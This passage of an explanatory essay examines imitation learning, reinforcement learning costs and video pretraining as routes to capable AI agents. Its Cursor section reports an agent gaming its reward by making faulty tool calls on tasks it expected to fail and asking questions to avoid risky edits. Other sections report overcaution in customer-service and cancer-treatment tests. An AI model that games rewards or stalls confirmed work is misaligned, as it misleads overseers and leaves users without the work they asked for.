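T is squared because the learner can make a mistake at any of T steps, and a mistake may lead it into unfamiliar situations where it can do badly for the rest of the task. With an ε of 0.1 per cent, the extra loss can reach 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman et al., 2020) describes the squared term as an inability to get back on track after a mistake.

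The extra loss grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any slip with little loss and the learner has practised in the situations that its own slips produce. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger to provide this practice. The learner acts, the expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. DAgger worked well in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert who can answer new questions, which internet data doesn't provide.

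Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from recordings alone is less fragile than this suggests. Their learner minimises the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, applied to the expert's actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

reward of expert − reward of learner ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded demonstrations, R is the largest total reward the task can pay, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the task doesn't appear. If a task pays a single reward at the end, a longer version need not require more demonstrations. If every step can pay up to 1, then R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of its square.

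The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell assume a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues assume a given number of complete demonstrations and ask how likely the learner is to depart from the expert at any point in a task. Until its first departure, the learner has not drifted from the situations the expert would face, and departing can lose it at most R. The logarithmic loss keeps the chance of a departure low over the whole task because longer demonstrations also contain more decisions to learn from. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner fell no further behind the expert as tasks got longer.

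The guarantee holds only if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly. The network should also use the same parameters at every step, as LLMs do. If the expert's choices vary at random and every step gives a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. If the network can't represent the expert exactly, errors can again multiply. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that better algorithms can reduce this error growth, but that there is a limit to how far any computationally efficient algorithm can do so.

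Internet text doesn't meet these conditions, since its many writers behave differently and no network reproduces them all exactly. Still, the newer theory weakens the case for the commenter's claim that agency might need real-world training. A model trained on recordings of long tasks won't necessarily imitate them badly, at least when it can see all the information the expert acted on.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

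In many recordings, the expert knew something that the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem this causes with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The recordings show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

A model trained on these recordings predicts them well. It gives each box a probability of one half and, after the expert opens one, predicts a prize. When the model itself has to choose, it picks box 1 at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because everyone in its data who opened box 1 found a prize. The true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

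The error comes from one term in Bayes' rule. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, the model calculates

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

The term P(a | θ) belongs there when somebody who knew θ made the choice. When the model made the choice without knowing θ, the choice carries no information about it. The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, which the mathematics of causality writes as do(a), and leave that term out:

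P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. It just can't learn anything from the fact that it opened it.

Over many steps, the delusion can outweigh the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five arms and an expert who knows which is best. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own pull as an expert's choice, which multiplies those odds by six. As a result, the odds double after a losing pull.

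In one of the paper's sample runs, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times and arm 1 was the best. In all three sample runs where pulls were treated as interventions, the model was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end.

Something similar could happen on the trip to Vienna. The blogger may have booked her hotel because a friend had stayed there, but left that out of her post. If an assistant imitates her and picks a hotel more or less at random, its history looks like an informed traveller's, so it may expect the hotel to be good and skip the reviews.

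The researchers propose training a model out of this by having it predict the expert's action, take its own, and then learn what the expert would have done. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger corrects for imperfect copying, whereas the delusion remains even if the model predicts the expert perfectly and has unlimited data. Recordings alone generally can't provide the correction. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what the model would have found. A different recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize was in box 2 that time.

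This is a stronger argument than accumulating error for the commenter's view that predicting and acting need different training. But the delusion hardly matters if the expert who produced the data knew no more than the model does, or if the model's observations soon reveal what the expert knew, as when a programming agent can read all the code that the original programmer saw. RL training also avoids the mistake, because the reward depends on what the model's actions achieve.

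Self-conditioning may be a form of the same delusion. In ordinary text, earlier errors are good evidence that the writer is careless and will make more. A model that treats its own errors as the same kind of evidence will imitate a careless writer.

### What scale and reinforcement learning change

Larger models are better at avoiding some of these failures. In the button experiments, when a history repeated one action many times, Gemma 2 2B chose that action again 96 per cent of the time, however little reward it gave. The 27B model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it was greedy and still explored too little. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models kept the running total correct for more turns. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers in the history were correct. Even these models did worse when the history contained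 wrong answers, so scale alone did not eliminate self-conditioning.

Models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The cause may be that RL rewards success instead of likely continuations, or that these models work out each answer without looking back at their earlier ones. Removing the earlier turns helped models that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation. Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations within a single answer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six without writing out its steps.

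Schmied and colleagues also found that RL made their models explore more, though not enough. They trained the 2B and 9B models on the rewards from the button task, using reasoning the models wrote themselves. After training, the 2B model tried 12 per cent more of the buttons. It also copied frequent actions half as often when the history contained few repetitions, but still copied them often when it contained many. A training bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent.

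They also trained the 2B model simply to imitate 32,000 recorded runs of UCB, and it did about as well as UCB itself. So a model can learn to explore from fixed data if the data include exploration. UCB acts only on rewards that the learner can also see, so Ortega's problem does not arise. But ordinary web text rarely records every failed attempt and the reason for the next one.

RL can also directly target the gap between reasoning and action. A small model that searches scientific papers may correctly work out that the answer is in another section and still repeat the same search. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with three and seven billion parameters, to draft a plan and then follow it, and rewarded the plan separately from the answer. The models became more efficient without losing accuracy, although efficiency is only an indirect sign that the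 gap narrowed.

Stronger models do better and fail in different ways. GPT-6.1 was right 93 per cent of the time on the test in which JEV had failed to combine facts and rules, and most of its errors came from misreading a fact. On customer-service tasks, it was often too cautious. In about one in six situations that called for using a tool, such as changing a customer's record, it wrote to the customer instead, usually after the customer had already confirmed the request.

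Excessive caution also appears in medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cases, a model's reasoning included the correct next step but its final decision did not follow it. This happened most often with the most cautious models. It happened least often with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but mainly because that model committed to a treatment more readily, and it often chose the wrong one.

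## What it costs to learn by acting

The commenter attributes the lag to low investment and slow real-world experience. To test this, we need to know how much a model can learn from one attempt at a task, how long the result takes, and how much developers have spent on such practice.

### How much one attempt can teach

Suppose the travel assistant takes 300 steps to book the trip to Vienna and then receives a reward of 1 or 0. If it succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average at most

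H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is what the toss of a fair coin reveals. The reward is most informative when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 per cent, nearly every attempt fails, as expected, and the average is only about 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. A month of work that ends in a pass or a fail carries no more information than a ten-second task with the same success rate.

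In pretraining, the model sees the correct token whether or not it would have produced that token itself. If it gave the correct token a probability of 1 per cent, seeing it provides −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, of information. An RL agent with a 1 per cent success rate needs about 100 attempts, on average, to see one success.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models get per token from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (RL). He estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In RL, a model gets at most one bit per attempt. Reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens per maths problem, so they got less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two uses a million tokens, which would yield at most about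 a millionth of a bit per token.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord points out that they may matter less than they seem to. Developers can give partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The bits also differ in value, because a reward always concerns success at the task, while much of the information in web text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

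*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of what pretraining teaches is noise for any particular task, and that RL removes this noise. This would explain why RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten updates, while ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. The essay also notes that RL works better than next-token training on a model's own successful attempts, even though next-token training gives feedback at every token.

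That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information in them is that they succeeded. With a reward of 0 or 1, the simple RL formula given earlier updates the network in the same direction as training on the successes. RL's advantage in practice probably comes from also training on the failures, since current methods usually compare several attempts at the same task and make the worse ones less likely.

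Developers can also add feedback within an attempt. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did this for a model whose attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (*Introducing Composer 2.5*, 2026). If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects the final reward, because hundreds of other calls went well. So the developers insert a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the model's token probabilities. They then train the model to give those probabilities without the hint. The model gets this feedback on the faulty step in addition to the reward for the whole attempt.

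### Why a good predictor makes practice cheaper

How much a model learns from each attempt depends most on how capable it is at the start. A comment quoted in *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* gives the example of a task that needs 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, and an average attempt yields 0.00002 bits of information. If better pretraining raises its success rate per step to 90 per cent, it completes the task 12 per cent of the time, and an average attempt yields about half a bit, some 26,000 times as much.

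So agency depended on prediction, because until a model could predict well enough to succeed occasionally, RL on long tasks had almost nothing to reinforce. The older game-playing agents had to learn everything from rewards, including how to make sense of the screen, so they needed enormous amounts of play. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* attributes the efficiency of RL on LLMs to how little is left to learn after pretraining. Ordinary web text contains few examples of agents at work, so developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. This raises the success rate before RL begins.

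People who build training tasks watch this success rate closely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 of them, at AI developers and their suppliers, for an article published in January 2026. Several wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. Developers therefore keep needing harder tasks as a model improves.

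Ord thinks that RL teaches a narrow range of skills because each attempt provides only a few bits of information. RL can make a model extremely good at what it practises, but it can't also teach thousands of unrelated skills the way pretraining does. DeepMind found that training an agent on one Atari game usually made it worse at learning another. Agents have improved most at programming and mathematics since 2023, which fits Ord's hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why they were bad at programming in the first place.

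### How long results take

If an agent needs N attempts, makes k of them at once and waits a time d for each result, its training takes

N × d / k

Running a million attempts, a thousand at a time, takes 1,000 days if each result takes a day, and about 17 hours if each takes a minute.

A developer can't always shorten the wait by running more copies, because RL needs attempts by the current version of the model. Training therefore alternates between collecting results and updating the network. If it requires 1,000 updates in sequence and each needs a day of collecting results, it takes 1,000 days even with a million copies. Recent attempts are especially important for LLMs. Agents that learned Atari games could reuse old attempts freely, but even slightly outdated ones can destabilise RL on an LLM.

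Programming suits this kind of training very well. Cursor, as quoted by Simon Willison, describes running hundreds of thousands of isolated programming environments at once. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that programming agents take about 7 to 18 minutes per task. If each update had to wait 15 minutes for a task to finish, 1,000 updates in sequence would take about ten and a half days, plus the time for the updates themselves.

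Cursor has also trained models on real use, the kind of experience the commenter expected to be slow. For the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for the company's main agent. In about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. At that pace, it could update the model about 1,750 times a year.

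In a comparison between versions, users kept 2.28 per cent more of the trained agent's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they come from a part of the environment that is hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues say a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Real-world training can therefore be fast for a company with many users, if those users react quickly. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour because most interactions are short. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come less often as agents take on longer tasks, but to be clearer because users will be judging finished work. If feedback took a month, Cursor could update its model only 12 times a year, however many users it had.

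### Damage, resets and unclear results

An agent in training has to fail many times, and each attempt should start from comparable conditions. Both requirements are hard to meet on live websites. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that the computation for a typical RL task costs $480, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. If the travel assistant made all 64 attempts on real sites and booked the non-refundable room every time, the rooms alone would cost 10,240 euros. The fares would also change between attempts, so it would be hard to tell whether a better result came from a better decision.

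Some companies don't want agents on their sites. Amazon has blocked most of them and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. So developers often train agents on copies of websites. Barber and Denain report prices from about $20,000 for a simple copy to about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. One researcher told them that many cheap copies are too buggy to be useful.

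These costs vary widely between kinds of work. The times for business and laboratory work below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Work | Time to a result | Starting again | Harm from failure | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Seconds to minutes | Restore a saved copy | Almost none in an isolated environment | Mostly automatic, but tests can miss bad design |
| Errands on the web | Minutes | Needs a replica of the site | Unwanted purchases and messages | Often automatic |
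| Running a business | Weeks to years | Impossible, because customers and competitors have moved on | Lost money and trust | Profit is measurable but depends on much besides the agent's decisions |
| Laboratory experiments | Hours to months | Needs new samples | Wasted materials, damaged equipment, injuries | Often measurable, but may need repeating |

Training robots involves many of the same problems as laboratory work. A simulation can avoid the delays and damage in all these fields, but only if it responds enough like the real thing.

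Agents can also learn to exploit automatic rewards. Cursor originally discarded attempts in which its agent called a tool incorrectly. The agent learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both behaviors and changed the reward. Someone who trains an agent on business decisions might not discover such a loophole for months.

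The slowest and least clear results are those that teach taste, the ability to judge which long and uncertain projects are worth starting. In RL, a model learns only from its own choices, so if developers choose the problem and write the test, it practices solving problems but not choosing them, like a student who only carries out her supervisor's experiments. Pretraining offers no practice at choosing either, because the model doesn't select what it reads.

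On this view, a model would need to choose its own questions and find out much later whether they were good. But a scientist may complete only a few dozen projects in a career and still develop good taste in research, so she must learn far more from each project than whether it succeeded. She notices which measurements surprised her and which of her colleagues' objections were right. Training on a single reward at the end of a project uses none of this information. Models may therefore need better ways to learn from what happens during a project more than they need thousands of completed projects. Nobody has yet shown that such methods would give them good taste.

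### What developers have spent on RL

Developers have published little about how much of their training computation went to RL in 2023. Ord describes the years up to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) quotes a January 2025 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on the new kind of RL.

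RL's share of training compute then rose quickly. OpenAI's o1, its first model trained with RL to reason at length, may have used about 1 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and o3 about 10 per cent. Both figures are illustrations from Ord's *How well does RL scale* (2025). OpenAI disclosed only that training o3 took ten times as much compute as training o1, and it almost certainly meant RL compute. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is firmer because DeepSeek described its methods. An xAI chart showed Grok 4 using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the model's training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining its base model. Most of that later training may have been RL.

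| Model | Released | RL compute as a share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Perhaps 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 20% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Perhaps 10% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100%, including other post-training |

The shares aren't strictly comparable. Cursor started from an existing model, and some developers get good results with very little RL by first training on the reasoning of a stronger model. RL's share was less than 0.01 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Shares of compute also understate RL's share of the cost, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's maximum speed and that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent.

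OpenAI's choices show the same shift. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so the improvements came from later training. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, writes that GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that by February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was working mostly on RL.

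Spending on environments has grown too. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. That is about a twentieth of what OpenAI, then a larger company, spent on research and development in 2025, which was $19 billion according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). For an individual task, the price and the cost of computation are much closer. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize puts the cost of computation at $2,400, assuming that developers reuse each task five times. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in concluding that developers should pay more for them.

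### Can the faster progress continue?

The growth in RL compute may explain why agents have improved faster since 2024, and it gives a reason to expect their progress to slow. When RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase RL a hundredfold and only about double the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. After that, RL compute can grow little faster than the developer's whole compute budget. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, whereas RL compute had grown tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3.

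On this basis, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that agents' progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Ord was more pessimistic. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 33 to 66 per cent, while the same increase in the compute used to answer the questions raised it from about 20 to 80. He inferred that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to raise scores as much as a hundredfold increase in answering compute does. He also argued that RL helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use. In October 2025 he thought that RL could be scaled up tenfold only once more before it became expensive.

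Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) gives reasons to doubt these numbers. OpenAI's charts had few points and no figures on the horizontal axis. In a smaller study, a better RL algorithm more than doubled the improvement from each increase in compute. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, so long reasoning doesn't stay expensive. A commenter on Ord's essay added that RL can teach skills that a model can't get from natural text, and developers may consider these skills worthwhile even if RL needs a lot of compute for each improvement.

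The compute available to the leading developers is also still growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) found that their compute could grow faster than the world's total supply if they took a larger share of it, though perhaps only for a few more years.

The predicted slowdown wasn't visible by late 2026, at least in how often agents complete long tasks. METR and OpenAI both still reported rapid improvement in November. Reliability may have improved more slowly. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80 per cent horizon had returned to its earlier, slower trend after o3, and rough estimates from OpenAI's data also show much less progress at 80 per cent than at 50. The arithmetic about RL's share is still correct, so either that share mattered less than the argument assumed, or something else, such as better algorithms or more total compute, made up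 for the slower growth.

### How much of the lag each reason explains

Lack of money can't be the main reason agents were so poor in March 2023. DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on R1's RL, and Amodei wrote that increasing spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Many companies could have afforded that in 2023, but they lacked a good enough starting model and a method that worked on it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) likewise attributes o1's gains to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute. Investment in research helped produce that method, so the commenter's first reason is stronger if it includes researchers' time.

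Investment explains more of what happened after the method worked. Developers increased RL compute perhaps a hundredfold or more in under two years, and agents improved most in the fields where companies had spent the most on practice. The effect of that spending is still hard to separate from the effect of better algorithms, because both came at the same time.

Slow real-world experience explains little of the lag in programming, because GPT-4 could complete only four-minute tasks even though the environment was always easy to copy. In running a business or doing laboratory research, slow experience and the difficulty of judging results probably explain much of the remaining gap. Errands like the trip to Vienna fall in between, because a developer can remove most of the delay by paying for a good replica of the airline's website.

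## Learning to act from recorded human behaviour

Learning from recordings of people at work would avoid most of the drawbacks of practice. A model can study a month-long project without waiting a month, and its mistakes in training don't affect real tasks such as hotel bookings. Pretraining arguably trains agency on internet datasets in a way that carries over to the real world, and every LLM developer was already using it when the 2023 commenter wrote that they knew of no such method.

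### Text as a record of people acting

People wrote most of the text on the internet, usually because they wanted something. A traveller emails a hotel to get a refund, and a programmer files a report to get a bug fixed. If each text is a record of somebody's actions, pretraining is imitation learning on a huge scale, and a pretrained LLM is already a policy. LLMs will write plans even when nobody asks for them. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work on its own.

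*Foom & Doom 2* explains that an LLM copies what it has read without any wish to do so, which is not how people learn. When a model sees in pretraining that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" itself in that context. A person who watches a skateboarder may get better at predicting what skateboarders do, but to ride a board she has to send commands to her own muscles, and she will try it only if she wants to.

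The essay attributes about 99 per cent of an LLM's competent behaviour to imitation, and illustrates this with guessed probabilities of producing a difficult proof. A network with random weights would succeed with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 per cent, and RL with verifiable rewards to 30 per cent. Pretraining would then account for 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95 per cent. But the last eight doublings turn a model that almost always fails into one worth using. The essay also warns that the 99 per cent rule might stop holding if RL grew enough, and in some models RL already uses as much compute as pretraining.

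The main objection is that most text leaves out what an agent needs. A blogger who writes about a trip to Vienna names her flight and her hotel, but not the pages she clicked through or the form that rejected her passport number. Writers usually remove their false starts before they publish, so a model trained on finished accounts gets few examples of mistakes and even fewer of recoveries. Debugging threads and the revision histories of programs are exceptions, which may be one more reason agents improved first at programming.

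Pretraining can teach a model a skill that prompting does not bring out. Prompting never got models to reason productively over tens of thousands of tokens. RL did, and developers then found that fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples of such reasoning could bring it out in a model that had not had that RL training. A thousand examples are too few to teach the skill from scratch, so pretraining must have supplied most of it. Some people also doubted that pretraining taught agency, because asking a model to think step by step improved its reasoning almost at once, but no prompt turned GPT-4 into a reliable agent. That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because prompting also failed to bring out long reasoning.

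### What a model can learn from someone else's experiments

An agent often has to find out how something works before it can use it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network could learn to do this purely by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with hidden causal links that changed from one episode to the next. An expert set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions.

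In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in systems where E depended mainly on D, and it earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's much more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. So it had learned to run experiments and use the results, even when they revealed a link that no recording contained. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

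In a harder task, the network saw images of objects and had to change them and pick them up to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It learned this much more readily when it also learned to predict a written explanation of each result. The researchers gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter LLM trained only to predict the next token. With four worked examples in its prompt covering two of the three properties, Chinchilla could handle the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

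The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that a system which only fits observed data can't reason about interventions. Lampinen and colleagues reply that results are still experimental evidence when a model reads about an experiment instead of running it. Their own data were unusually helpful, however, because the expert always experimented before choosing, so the recordings contained all the information the final choice was based on. This avoids the problem of the prize and the frog, where the expert knew something that the recordings left out. The systems were also small, with few possible experiments, and the network had an unlimited supply of fresh recordings. The researchers expect models that also practise to develop more robust strategies.

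### Turning video into recorded actions

The web holds millions of hours of video of people using software and playing games, but most of it doesn't show which keys they pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave booking flights as an example of a task that is hard to learn by RL and lacks a large public set of recordings labelled with the user's actions. Working mostly at OpenAI, they developed a way around the lack of labels and tested it on Minecraft.

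They first paid contractors to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. With 1,962 hours of this play, they trained an inverse dynamics model, which looks at a whole clip and infers the action at each moment:

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are all the frames of the clip and aₜ is the action at time t. The researchers used this model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web. They then trained a policy to predict the labels from past and present frames only, by minimising

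− Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

This is the pretraining formula with video frames as the context and actions in place of words.

The inverse dynamics model's task is easier because its input includes what happened after the action. If a V appears in a search box, somebody almost certainly pressed V. A policy has to predict the key press in advance, which would require guessing that the person wants to go to Vienna. Inferring actions took about a hundredth as much data as predicting them, and the researchers found that 100 hours of labelled play would have worked about as well as the 1,962 they used.

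### Minecraft with and without practice

Imitation alone produced a weak player. The policy made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. A crafting table is one of the first things a player needs, and a skilled player can make one in under a minute. Among policies trained on different amounts of video, only those with more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables.

Baker and colleagues then trained the policy in the game with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes to make. The policy played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or 25 years of Minecraft. A network that started reinforcement learning with random weights never reliably collected even a log, because chopping one takes 60 attack actions in a row. The pretrained policy, after some extra imitation of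 videos about the early game, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 12 per cent for human players. The researchers had to penalise the policy for drifting too far from the imitation-trained policy it started from, because otherwise it forgot skills before they became useful.

With this algorithm, web video alone didn't produce a good agent, but practice failed without the video. An agent can also get started without imitation. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that a system called Dreamer found diamonds with no human data, after up to 100 million steps in the game.

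A later version, Dreamer 4, needed no practice in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built it around a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The system first learns to predict the next frames of recorded Minecraft play from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, it practises by RL inside the world model, which generates the frames that would follow each action.

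In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent and made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. A policy that started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated the same recorded human play made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent.

A world model also addresses part of the problem with the prize and the frog, because it can estimate what would have happened if the player had acted differently. That estimate can still be biased, because a model that learned only from successful play would predict that most actions end well. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the model's predictions on unselected play. They also kept the agent's current task from influencing the predictions, so the agent could change them only through its actions.

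Dreamer 4 depended on people for things that web video wouldn't easily supply. Its 2,541 hours of recordings came from contractors and included their actions, and its rewards came from a log of game events. The agent followed a fixed series of prompts naming the next item to get, so it never had to plan the route to a diamond. The paper also overstates how much less data Dreamer 4 used than VPT. Its figure of 100 times less is based on 270,000 hours for VPT, which Baker and colleagues report as the total before filtering. They trained on 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

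In another experiment, the researchers supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On one measure of image accuracy, the world model still got 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions, and on another it got the full benefit. They also withheld all actions from the Nether and the End, two regions of the game that look very different from its main world. The world model still got at least about three quarters of the benefit there. This suggests that a world model could learn most of what it needs from unlabelled video, although Hafner and colleagues tested only the accuracy of its predictions, not an agent that had practised in it.

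### Screen recordings and unfamiliar programs

Minecraft is a single program, but an assistant that books trips has to use a different website for each job. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 39,000 YouTube tutorials on subjects such as Excel and Windows, and extracted 1.52 million steps. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on these steps and then on human demonstrations completed 15.8 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test set on an Ubuntu desktop, compared with 9.3 per cent when trained on the demonstrations alone.

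The improvement is notable because the labels were often wrong. Reviewers checked 500 and found about two thirds were right. In a separate test, the labeller missed 92 per cent of single key presses, which often change little on the screen. But GPT-5 wrote a line of reasoning for every step, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-5 rather than from the people in the videos.

Lu and colleagues also found that the model with video training completed more tasks when it was allowed more actions, though only about six more out of 369, while the model without video training did not improve. They think long tutorials taught the first model to persist after mistakes. The test may overstate transfer, because the tutorials may have covered some of the same programs. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes a similar method that can also help an agent with an unfamiliar task more directly, by finding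 a relevant tutorial and giving it to the agent as an example.

Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 is a much larger attempt. According to *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company trained a labeller on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of video. It then trained FDM-1 on part of this video to predict the next key press or mouse movement, without starting from a language model. FDM-1 can take in well over an hour of video at once, whereas the VPT policy had a memory of six seconds. In the company's tests, training on automatic labels led to better mouse control than training on the contractors' own recordings, but slower progress at typing.

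In one test of transfer, the company fine-tuned FDM-1 on less than an hour of driving data, and the model then steered a car around a block in San Francisco by pressing arrow keys. It also predicted the right key more often than a version with the same video encoder but no training on screen recordings. This evidence comes from demonstrations and internal tests, and it doesn't include a success rate on unfamiliar software. Investors put $75 million into the six-person company in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026).

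Transfer is easier to measure in games, because researchers can leave a game out of the training data. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos in which players show a picture of their controller with the pressed buttons lit up. A program read the players' actions from these pictures, covering 40,000 hours of play across more than 1,000 games. The researchers then left one game out of training, fine-tuned their model on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with a network of the same design that had learned only from that game.

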